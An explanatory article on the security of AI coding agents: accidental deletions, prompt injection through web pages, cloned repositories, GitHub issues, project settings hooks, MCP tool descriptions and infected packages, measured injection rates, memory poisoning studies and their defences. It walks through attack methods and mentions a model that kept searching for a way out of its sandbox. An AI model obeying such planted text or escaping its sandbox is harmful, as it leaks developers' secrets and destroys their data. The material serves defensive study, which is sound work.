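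Different permissions would have prevented each accident, so Amazon is largely right about prevention. But its argument leaves out that the model affects how often an agent attempts a damaging action. OpenAI's earlier models gave up and returned to the user when a sandbox stopped them, while the newer one kept looking for a way out. A company that buys a model can't do much about its persistence, but it can immediately change the permissions to limit how much the agent can destroy.

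However, platforms don't always offer the right permission. Crane says that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Those limits restrict where a token works, but Crane also complained about what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for domains on its live service, a token limited to production could probably still have deleted the production volume. Customers were still asking for scoped keys in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread that sungkhum started on Railway's forum after the incident.

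Delayed deletion would have been easier, because Railway already had it on its website. A volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion requested through the API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. Railway knew about the difference before the PocketOS accident. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume, and an employee explained in the thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the window to the API.

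The 48-hour delay before deletion helps only if someone notices in time, and a delay that starts on Friday evening ends before Monday morning. The pending deletion also has to be obvious. In August, a customer called meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the volumes were still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily do the same.

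A backup helps only if the credential that deletes the data can't also delete the copy. In Crane's case, the credential could delete Crane's own backups but not Railway's off-site ones. Even a separate copy may be old or incomplete, and backups saved only part of the data in the July accident with Opus 5. Recovery can also depend on luck. Docker describes an investor who asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to tidy his wife's computer and lost a folder with 15 years of family photos. He recovered them because Apple's cloud storage keeps deleted files for 30 days.

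None of this helps when the agent publishes something. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request on GitHub, but several contestants had already seen the training trick it leaked and used it in their own entries. The next six record-setting entries cite the pull request. If Anthropic's reviewer had let the internal report go to the public site, deleting the page afterwards wouldn't have removed the copies other people had made.

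## How text written by outsiders takes control of an agent

In those accidents, nobody outside the company was trying to cause harm. But an outsider who wants the production password or a change to the login code may be able to get it by putting text where the agent will read it, without breaking into the laptop.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example close to the login task. A developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in an authentication module. An attacker has tampered with a file that the tests use, so the test output includes an official-looking note. According to the note, a signing key has changed, and putting the new key into a certain source file will repair the build. The attacker chose that key and can forge logins once the agent commits it. The note contains only an instruction to edit ordinary source code, which is the agent's job,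 with no mention of a secret file or a suspicious command.

### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Web applications had a similar problem, now largely solved. They used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into the command's text, so a visitor who typed part of a command could get the database to run it. Programmers learned to send the command and the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Nothing enforces such a separation in a language model's context window, as Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies.

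A harness can mark where a web page begins and ends, and companies train their models to distrust instructions between the marks. This often works, but it is a learned tendency, so it fails some of the time. Distrusting instructions is harder in a repository, where some of them are legitimate. Jha and colleagues point out that a README file (a project's introductory page) legitimately tells the reader to install a package and run a command. The agent has to follow some of those instructions to do its job, so it can't ignore every instruction in a file. An attacker can also split a request into harmless-looking pieces and put them in a README, a code comment and a configuration file, for the agent to combine over several steps.

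Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority and is steered by someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to its own system folder, which also held the billing records. A user told it to save some debugging output to the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to distinguish writing for the user from writing for itself.

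A stranger can't open the .env file on the developer's laptop, but the agent can. If the stranger's text determines which file the agent opens, the operating system treats the access as the developer's account opening the developer's file.

### Web pages and cloned repositories

Agents look up documentation and error messages on the web, and a page can contain text that a browser doesn't display but an agent still reads. If the agent copies that text into its notes, the text can reach later sessions too. Heaton reports in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (2026) that in October 2026 the security company Adversa AI got GitHub Copilot CLI, running unattended, to send a file of production secrets to an outside server after reading one web page. According to Heaton, GitHub doesn't treat this as a vulnerability because, in its view, the user chose to point the agent at untrusted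 content.

A cloned repository brings in more outside text than a single page, and the developer usually wants the agent to act on some of it. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network. The repository contained no malicious code, only normal-looking setup instructions. A package failed on first use, with an error message that gave a setup command to run. That command fetched further commands from a server the attacker controlled. An agent that followed the instructions and ran the command to fix the error gave the attacker a live connection to the machine with the developer's privileges. Reading the whole repository beforehand wouldn't have revealed the harmful commands, because they arrived only when the setup command ran.

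To measure how often text in a repository can redirect an agent, Bouras and colleagues gave agents five Python repair tasks and planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, the AGENTS.md file that loads automatically, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a source file, or the output of a command. The agents carried out the planted action in 33 to 47 of 75 runs, depending on which of three ordinary permission schemes the harness used. Under the researchers' own scheme, which gave each subagent only the permissions for its part of the job, the number fell to 3 of 75. The researchers were testing their own scheme on a small set of tasks, but the high rates under the ordinary schemes are informative because two of the three did restrict the agents. Those two schemes set permissions for the task as a whole, so an agent that only had to run the tests could still edit the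 source.

### Issues and pull requests

GitHub's argument about the user's choice is weaker when the agent runs on a build server, because the server starts it automatically. Many projects use such agents to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. On a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan, working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, used titles, issue texts and comments to steal credentials from three such agents. Anthropic's security review agent posted its own API key and a GitHub token as "findings" in a comment on the pull request. GitHub's agent withheld secrets from commands, scanned for secrets in the output and restricted network access. Guan got past all three protections, and the stolen credentials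 left through an ordinary push to the repository, which the agent had to be able to make.

Novee Security presented the most detailed work on this route at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that the flaws were in the three vendors' own repositories, with default settings, and that one untrusted issue could be enough to exploit them. Novee's Elad Meged describes the attack in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). A stranger posts a tidy bug report that contains a few commands. The agent proposes running them, the harness approves them because each looks safe, and the workflow posts the output to the public thread. In Anthropic's case, the output included secrets.

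The other two vendors' agents failed differently. Google's Gemini CLI didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had configured, and Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Pillar Security also reported the flaw, and its *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes using a public issue to gain Editor access to a Google Cloud project, which allows changes to most of what the project contains. OpenAI's Codex was vulnerable in workflows with several stages that share a folder, because a later stage trusted whatever an earlier one had written there, even if the earlier one had been reading a stranger's text.

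Meged argues that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism" and that the real flaws were in the harness's decisions about what to trust. He builds agents for security testing, so he stands to gain if filtering prompts isn't enough, but his results support his argument. The leak came from combining two steps that are each reasonable on their own, approving a harmless command and posting its output.

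Anthropic patched each flaw that Novee reported and paid for the reports. Meged says each patch showed him where the new boundary was and so where to look next, though he adds that the patches weren't careless. In the last round he recovered secrets by a route the earlier fixes had left open, without any connection to a server of his own. Google and OpenAI also issued fixes, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 other public repositories, whose owners may have to correct the workflow files themselves.

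### Settings that load when a project opens

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the repository, so that it behaves the same way for everyone on a team. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change that file, and reviewers tend to skim it because it doesn't look like code. *Caught in the Hook*, by Check Point researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), showed that an attacker could use the file to run commands and steal a key.

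The settings can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as to format code after each edit. The researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code showed a dialog for confirming that they trusted the folder, with wording about running files "with your permission". They accepted, expecting another prompt before anything ran, but the calculator opened at once. An attacker could have put any command in the hook.

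Claude Code also starts a project's MCP servers by running commands listed in the repository. The user was supposed to approve these servers, but the repository's settings could supply the approval, and the researchers' command then ran before they could read the trust dialog. Another setting changed where Claude Code sent its requests. Since it sent several requests before the user had answered the dialog, an attacker could use a malicious repository to collect the user's Anthropic API key. If the key belonged to a shared workspace, the attacker could also read, replace or delete files that colleagues had uploaded.

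The harness itself ran the commands and sent the key, so even a model that never fell for an injected instruction would not have stopped these attacks. Anthropic fixed all of these flaws between August and December 2025, before Check Point published the details. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it starts a project's MCP servers or sends any requests. For hooks, Anthropic made the warning clearer, which helps only if the developer reads it.

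### Tool descriptions and infected packages

Whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools and can change them later. The harness usually loads these descriptions before the user has typed anything. The operator can therefore use one to inject an instruction, such as to include a file's contents with each request, and it can affect the agent even when the task doesn't involve that tool. A server's responses carry the same risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot CLI that could cause the harness to classify a harmful command as read-only. The advisory lists server responses, along with repository files, as a way for an attacker to influence the agent's commands.

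Injected text can also add a tool. Bouras and colleagues cite a 2025 Cursor flaw, since fixed, in which an injected instruction led the agent to create an MCP configuration file containing the attacker's command, which Cursor then ran.

An infected package runs the attacker's code on the machine, and that code can give instructions to the agent. In August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. The malware looked for command-line agents the developer had installed, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started them with their permission prompts switched off and asked them, in plain English, to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets. It then uploaded what it found to public repositories it created under the victims' GitHub accounts. npm removed the infected versions within hours, and GitHub later disabled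 the repositories.

An agent can judge whether an unfamiliar file looks valuable, and a request in English contains little that a virus scanner would recognise. The Nx malware could still have searched the disk without an agent, as Shai-Hulud 2 did a few months later. The agents of that time ran on much older models, and a current agent might refuse the request. Heaton reports that a more recent worm infected more than 400 npm packages and plants hooks that run it again whenever the developer opens a project or starts a coding agent. This abuses the feature that Check Point examined, and if the developer commits the settings file, the hooks reach colleagues as well.

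### How often injection succeeds against current models

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. The most favourable figures come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent meets an injected instruction while it works, and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as stolen data, financial fraud or phishing for credentials. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July, each with and without its automated reviewer. The counts in the table's last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

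| Models and mode | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode (with reviewer) | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| The latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160, if this means the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode (with reviewer) | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

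The results in this table mostly reflect the models' own resistance to attacks, though Anthropic presents them as evidence for auto mode. Without a reviewer, the Claude models already resisted all but about two attacks, so the test can't measure how much the reviewer adds to them. The reviewer's effect is clearer in the OpenAI rows, where it stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

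Anthropic paid for the comparison and sells one of the products in it. The scenarios were hidden from Anthropic, which makes the result more credible, but some of the conditions may still have affected the comparison. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own tools, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published.

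A more serious limit is that Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then ran them unchanged on the newer ones. The newer models were treated alike in that none had faced these exact attacks, but someone who wants a particular company's keys will try a text on the current model, see how it fails and rewrite it. Jha and colleagues cite an analysis that finds reported robustness overstated because the attacks tested don't adapt in this way. The number of scenarios also matters, because ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent attacks. Even if none of 72 scenarios works, up to about 4% of similar ones still could (at the 95% confidence level).

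Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. Later in August, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. That figure is for a single attack, so it doesn't contradict the zero rate across a fixed set, but an attacker needs only one method that works.

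Other tests allow repeated attempts. A chart that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* puts an attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance within 15 attempts is 20.0%. OpenAI's own tests put the average success rate of indirect attacks on the same model at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Results for one model therefore vary several-fold with the attacks and the rules of the test, and none gives the probability that a particular developer will have a password stolen.

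In both comparisons that cover the two companies, Anthropic's newest models were much harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. These tests also measure only whether a model follows injected text, so they wouldn't have detected the Claude Code settings that ran commands before the model had read anything.

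### What an attacker needs to steal a secret

An attacker can steal a secret through injected text only if the agent can reach the secret, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Without all three, the theft fails even if the model follows the injected instruction.

In *GitLost*, Levi describes an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows that could read an organisation's private repositories and that also read issues in its public repository, where any stranger could post. Levi's team at Noma Security posted an issue there and got private data back.

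A way to send data out is the easiest condition to overlook, because it doesn't have to involve an unfamiliar server. In Guan's attacks, the secrets went out through a comment and an ordinary push on GitHub, which the agent needed for its work. Limiting the network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped these attacks only if the limit blocked GitHub.

On the laptop with the failing login tests, the production password is in .env, the packages the agent fetches contain text written by strangers, and nothing restricts where the agent can send data. Moving the password off the machine would prevent its theft without making the agent less useful for this job. It wouldn't prevent the attack with the forged signing key, because that attacker already knows the key and only needs the agent to write it into the code.

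## What agents remember between sessions, and how false memories are planted

Most injected instructions work only while the planted text is in the context window, which the harness discards when the session ends. But if an agent with persistent memory copies the text into its notes, the text can affect a session weeks later, when the web page or bug report it came from may no longer exist.

### Where a coding agent keeps its memory

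Coding agents commonly have four kinds of persistent memory.

| Kind | Who can write it | When it takes effect | How a user can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | Anyone who can commit to the repository, and any agent that can edit files there | The harness loads them at the start of every session | Open the files; git shows each committed change and its author |
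| Notes the agent writes itself | The agent, based on anything it read or did | The harness usually loads them at the start of a session, up to a size limit | Open the notes as text |
| Searchable store of past sessions | The agent, or a separate program that summarises its sessions | When a search finds an entry that fits the current task | Search the store |
| Saved permission rules | The harness, when the user approves a command for good, and anyone who can edit the settings file | When the agent asks to run a matching command | Open the settings file |

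Instruction files can be harder to inspect than they appear in the table. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code reads a user's standing instructions from CLAUDE.md, but that file can import others, which can import more, up to five levels deep. The /memory command lists the files a session has loaded. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex collects instructions from several folders, taking at most one file from each as it goes from the top of the project down to the folder where it is working. Later files override earlier ones, so a reviewer who checks only the top-level file can miss the instructions that override it.

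Claude Code writes notes for itself on build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has picked up from the user's corrections. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of these notes, according to Anthropic's documentation. Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default according to OpenAI's *Memories*. An optional Codex add-on also forms memories from the user's screen, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* advises pausing it before meetings or when sensitive content is visible.

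A searchable store suits a collection that is too large to load, such as Dostal's nearly 16,000 notes. For each request, the software selects entries that seem relevant, often by comparing their meaning with that of the request. A user can search the store too, but is unlikely to read all of it.

The harness applies saved permission rules itself, so a rule that allows a command takes effect every time. The other kinds of memory work only through the model. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and the agent's notes as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. The model will usually follow a line in CLAUDE.md that says not to touch the production database, but it is not guaranteed to.

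### How outside text becomes a memory

An agent can store a stranger's text without being told to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes into memory. The simplest is an explicit instruction in a document or web page to remember something. The agent's maker may also have told it to save whatever seems useful, and a false claim can seem useful. When the context window fills up, the harness may summarize the session, and text that an attacker has repeated in several places looks important enough to keep. Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an outsider's text added.

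Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most dangerous kind of memory to poison, because the agent follows them step by step but only takes stored facts into account. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, also refines its procedures in later runs. It treats every step that ran without an error as proven, so a harmful step becomes more established each time it runs without one.

### A formal model, and three sessions on the login module

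Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory attacks, describe the whole process with two equations. Number the sessions t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The user's request in session t is x_t. The full record of the session is τ_t, which includes the request, each action, the result of each action, and the final reply. The contents of memory after the session are M_t:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

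U is whatever the memory system does when it writes, such as extracting facts, merging entries or summarising. The new memory depends on the old memory and on everything in the session, including text that came back from tools. The other equation describes reading:

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

Here ρ is the retrieval method, and c_t is the text the harness gives the model along with the new request.

Suppose an attacker adds a text p to one tool result, such as a web page, in session t₀. That result is part of τ_{t₀}, so U can carry p into M_{t₀}. In the next session, retrieval depends only on M_{t₀} and the new request, so deleting or correcting the original page doesn't change what the agent retrieves. Retrieval also can't take into account where an entry came from unless U stored that information with it.

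The model is a simplification, because real coding agents may also write notes mid-session, and users may edit those notes. It still fits the login module well.

**Session 1.** The developer asks the agent to fix the failing login tests. The agent searches for an error message and finds a web page where a stranger has written that login tests for this framework need a helper package from a certain address. The agent repairs the tests without the package but saves the claim as a tip, so M₁ contains it. That evening, the site's owner notices the false claim and removes it from the page.

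**Session 2.** The developer asks for new wording on the sign-up page. If the agent's memory is a searchable store, ρ(M₁, x₂) probably returns nothing about tests. If it is a notes file that loads every session, c₂ includes the claim, but the agent has no reason to use it. The session looks normal either way, and M₂ = U(M₁, τ₂) still contains the claim.

In session 3, the developer asks for tests of the password reset. c₃ = ρ(M₂, x₃) includes the tip, which looks like the project's own experience, and the agent installs the package. The developer chose "don't ask again" for package installations months ago, so no permission prompt appears, and the stranger's code runs with the developer's access. The tests pass, and the agent records that the helper package works.

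M₃ now contains two entries about the package, and the newer one describes something that really happened in the project. If the developer finds and deletes the original tip, the newer entry remains. Yang and colleagues use "persistence" to mean that the original entry survives, and "propagation" to mean that new or rewritten entries carry the same content.

### How often planted memories work

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a developer's setup, testing attacks on Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In each test, the user asked the agent to answer a harmless quiz question in a file. The text around the question, written in the user's voice, asked the agent to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain account to every new calendar event. To test that rule, the researchers requested an ordinary event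 in a new session and checked whether the agent invited the account. They created 360 test files by combining 30 questions, four rules and three formats (plain text, PDF and image).

They report two main measures. The injection success rate is the share of injection trials in which the rule entered the agent's persistent memory. The cross-session attack success rate is the share of new-session trials in which the stored rule made the agent leak private information. On OpenClaw, these rates were 73.7% and 55.5%, and on Claude Code they were 66.9% and 81.7%. The second rate can exceed the first because it counts only the new-session trials. If the rule was in memory in all of those trials, as the definition suggests, about 41% of the planted files on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code would lead to a leak.

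The difference between the harnesses may come from how they read memory. Claude Code loads its notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, retrieves memory only when the agent decides to search for it. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The attack can also have little visible effect in the session where it arrives. When Claude Code ran on the model Qwen3-Max, the agent leaked information in 6.4% of the original sessions but in 70.0% of the later ones, so this combination would look fairly safe in a test that ended with the original session.

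The researchers used Qwen3-Max and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 in this study, so neither harness ran a Claude model. The tasks were office work in a simulated workspace. In May, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden in Memory* that the choice of model matters a great deal. They tested six models, all of which now have newer rivals, by hiding false memories in 700 combinations of document and goal. The documents included code and legal filings. Some of the false memories were meant to change how the assistant talks, and others to change what it does. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories aimed at actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

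For the later stages, the researchers put false memories into the store themselves, so that every model faced the same number. When the user's next request was related to the false memory, retrieval found it in 94% to 98% of cases. Once it was retrieved, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. The paper's abstract reports this second range, which covers only cases where storage and retrieval had already succeeded. When the request was unrelated, retrieval found the false memory in 13% to 18% of cases. The whole attack, from planted document to harmful action, succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases for related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% for unrelated ones.

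The harness makes a similar difference when the model stays the same. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and Hermes with one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 3,240 test cases. On average across the types of attack, the false entry reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once stored, it affected a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the overall rate at which a false entry was both stored and affected a later session, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily, and it puts its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context window) at the start of every session.

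These studies follow a false memory through one or a few later sessions, while MemoryDojo follows it through as many as 60. It has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks and compares five memory systems that developers can attach to an agent. In the main experiment, a poisoned tool result appears once, in the first session, and the attacker does nothing more. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one type of work, with attack texts that another model had tuned to each memory system.

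| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Before tuning, the attack had affected between 14.5% and 45.7% of the sequences. The harm depends on what a memory system retrieves as well as what it stores. Graphiti, for example, keeps a full record of each session but returns only short facts about how things relate. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the poison, although the full record contained it word for word.

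The poison spread to later memory entries in all five systems. With A-MEM and the tuned attack, 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included a poisoned entry written after the original, as in the third login session. A long, harmless history weakened the attack. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's later tasks showed no effect, and 5.3% of Memora's were affected. But even then, 45.2% of Memora's sequences went wrong at least once, and a single wrong action can be enough to cause harm when it involves a credential.

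These tests don't measure the risk in an ordinary coding session. The rates could be higher there because coding agents read more outside text that they legitimately have to follow, but newer models should bring them down, since the newest ones resist injected instructions better than most of the models tested.

### Checking entries before the agent stores them

The obvious defence is to check each entry before storing it and reject the harmful ones. In July, *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 hand-checked cases, ten models (including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three forms of memory. Some cases used a single openly harmful entry, such as a false address for the company's production service. Others split the harm across entries that each look innocent, for example that there are two environments, that the new one is faster, and that it is at a given address.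 A third kind used dormant entries, such as an instruction to copy the monthly financial report to an outsider, which do nothing until a certain situation comes up. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's answer matched what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single harmful entry | Harm split across entries | Dormant entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
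| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The check before storage is clearly worth having. It cut the success rate of single harmful entries by about 90%, and accuracy on clean tasks hardly changed. It does worse on the other types because it judges an entry before the harm is present. Each part of a split message is plausible on its own, and a dormant instruction may be something a real user would want the agent to remember.

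Existing detectors for prompt injection have the same difficulty. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best one caught 67.7% of the memory attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. The false tip about the helper package belongs to this harder group.

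Instructions to the model can also help, until the attacker adapts. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, a carefully tuned warning against storing memories from outside documents cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about behaviour from 95.0% to 6.2%. The rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers optimised the attack against that warning. With the same warning, no attack in either form succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

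### Why a check at writing time comes too late for a stored entry

In the formal model, a check at writing time is part of U. It can keep p out of M_{t₀}, but if p gets past it, the next session calls ρ, which doesn't repeat the check. A filter turned on today also doesn't remove an entry stored last month. Replacing the model doesn't clear the notes either, so a new model still receives the false tip, even if it would never have stored it.

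Huang and colleagues tested reminding the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask again before acting on a stored rule that could disclose information. With the calendar rule on Claude Code, the reminder reduced how often the agent stored the rule from 83.3% to 6.7% when it came from a PDF, but only from 96.7% to 84.4% when it came from plain text. Once the rule was in memory, the attack worked in 96.7% of new sessions, with or without the reminder.

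The reminder to ask before acting evidently failed, perhaps because a rule in memory looks like the user's own wish. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results also suggest this. It was by far the best of the six models at refusing to store false memories about actions, but it still acted on 60% of those it retrieved for a related request.

### Recording where an entry came from

A memory system can record each entry's origin, which U normally discards, and pass it to the later session. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), mostly at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, built such a system in *PerMIT*. It treats only the user's typed input and confirmed exact values as trusted. Anything from tools, web pages or files stays untrusted, and the main model sees a placeholder instead of the content. A separate model without tools searches the untrusted entries. Before the main model can read one of them or pass it to a sensitive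 tool, a person or another model must accept it on a confirmation screen that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

In the third login session, that screen would show that the package's address came from a stranger's web page. The developer would have a real chance to catch the problem, because the screen separates what the agent learned while working on the project from what it once read.

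Jiang and colleagues proved that an untrusted entry can't reach a sensitive tool without such a confirmation, and checked the core of the proof by computer. The proof doesn't guarantee that the reviewer decides correctly. If the reviewer accepts a false entry, the entry becomes trusted, and the agent can reuse its value with the same tool without asking again. They also tested the system on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted memory tries to send out private data in a later session. With language models as reviewers, no attack succeeded on any of four main models. When the system accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so the separation provides a good part of the protection. They left testing attacks tailored to the reviewing models for later work.

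### Limiting retrieval, expiry and human review

When an agent retrieves fewer memory entries, a planted one is less likely to influence it. In Gao and colleagues' test, preferring reliable sources reduced the success rate from 51.7% to 17.0% for attacks that split a message across several entries, because these attacks fail if one part is missing. It barely affected the other types, which need only one entry. Narrow retrieval also leaves out useful notes, and attackers will imitate the notes most relevant to a task.

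Expiry is largely untested. Gao and colleagues list gradual forgetting as a subject for future work. In Codex, notes that the agent uses often survive longer and those it never uses fade, according to *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026). But a false tip that the agent keeps following would also survive longer. A fixed expiry date would remove the tip however often the agent used it, but the agent's new entry about the package in the third login session would start with a fresh date.

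Waiting for a planted rule to fade isn't reliable either. Huang and colleagues had the agents answer five harmless questions between the planting and the test. On Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the calendar rule's success rate fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%, while that of a rule about filling in forms fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

Human review can undo the damage if the reviewer finds the right entry. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from what the model retrieved, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. Finding those entries is difficult in a large memory. Osmani's rule that a lead approves every line of AGENTS.md is practical for a short file that changes through pull requests, but not for 16,000 notes. A reviewer who sees only the text of the helper-package tip has little reason to doubt it, so reviewers also need a record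 of where it came from. There is also little evidence on how well people review memories. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who always decides correctly, and they say the effort of human review still needs to be measured.

### The cost of forgetting

An agent without memory can't carry a planted instruction into the next session, but it also loses anything useful it learned. Dostal's agents would hit the same failing Android build every night without the earlier warning, and the assistant in NordLayer's account leaked the same passwords in session after session.

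Trojan Hippo gives a rough idea of how much ability agents lose without memory. Jiang and colleagues averaged scores for seven abilities, on a scale of 0 to 100. The four models scored 4 to 18 without memory and 68 to 99 with an undefended searchable store. The attack succeeded against that store in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on the model. Because the benchmark tests memory, the gap in scores would be smaller in work that rarely depends on past sessions.

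The intermediate options reduce an agent's abilities less. Storing only the user's own prompts stopped every attack on the searchable store, with average scores of 62 to 87, but some models lost at least one ability almost entirely. This rule would be especially limiting for a coding agent, because most of its lessons come from error messages and test results rather than the user's prompts. PerMIT, with each model reviewing its own confirmations, scored 83 to 93. With a perfect reviewer, it would have scored up to six points more, because no good entries would have been rejected. PerMIT also searches memory differently from the undefended store, so these scores don't show that confirmation makes an agent more capable.

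Dash and colleagues conclude that the same design choices make memory both useful and easy to poison, and their comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes supports this. But the ETH Zurich research on instruction files suggests that more memory isn't always more useful. OpenAI advises keeping required guidance in AGENTS.md or other documents in the repository and treating Codex's memories as a helpful extra. If developers move the few lessons that matter into AGENTS.md through a reviewed pull request, they should lose little by clearing the agent's own notes from time to time.

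## What changes when many agents run at once

Nobody has a reliable count of coding-agent sessions and accidents, so suppose each session has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, such as deleting a live database. A developer who runs five sessions every working day would then wait 200 working days, on average, for the first failure. Dostal's fleet ran 1,047 sessions on its busiest day, so at the same rate it would average about one serious failure on a day like that.

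If p is the chance of failure per session, the average number of failures in n sessions is n × p. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that gives one failure on average and a 63% chance of at least one.

### Why failures arrive together

The agents in a fleet usually share a model, instruction files, notes and credentials, so their failures aren't independent. If one agent reaches the production database because of a false note, others probably will too. As long as each session's risk stays at 0.1%, the average number of failures doesn't change, but failures are more likely to happen together. The table compares three simple cases for a batch of 1,000 sessions. A "shared fault" is one that makes every session in the batch fail.

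| Source of the risk | Average failures | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| Half separate, half a shared fault | 1 | 39% | 0.05% |
| Only a shared fault | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

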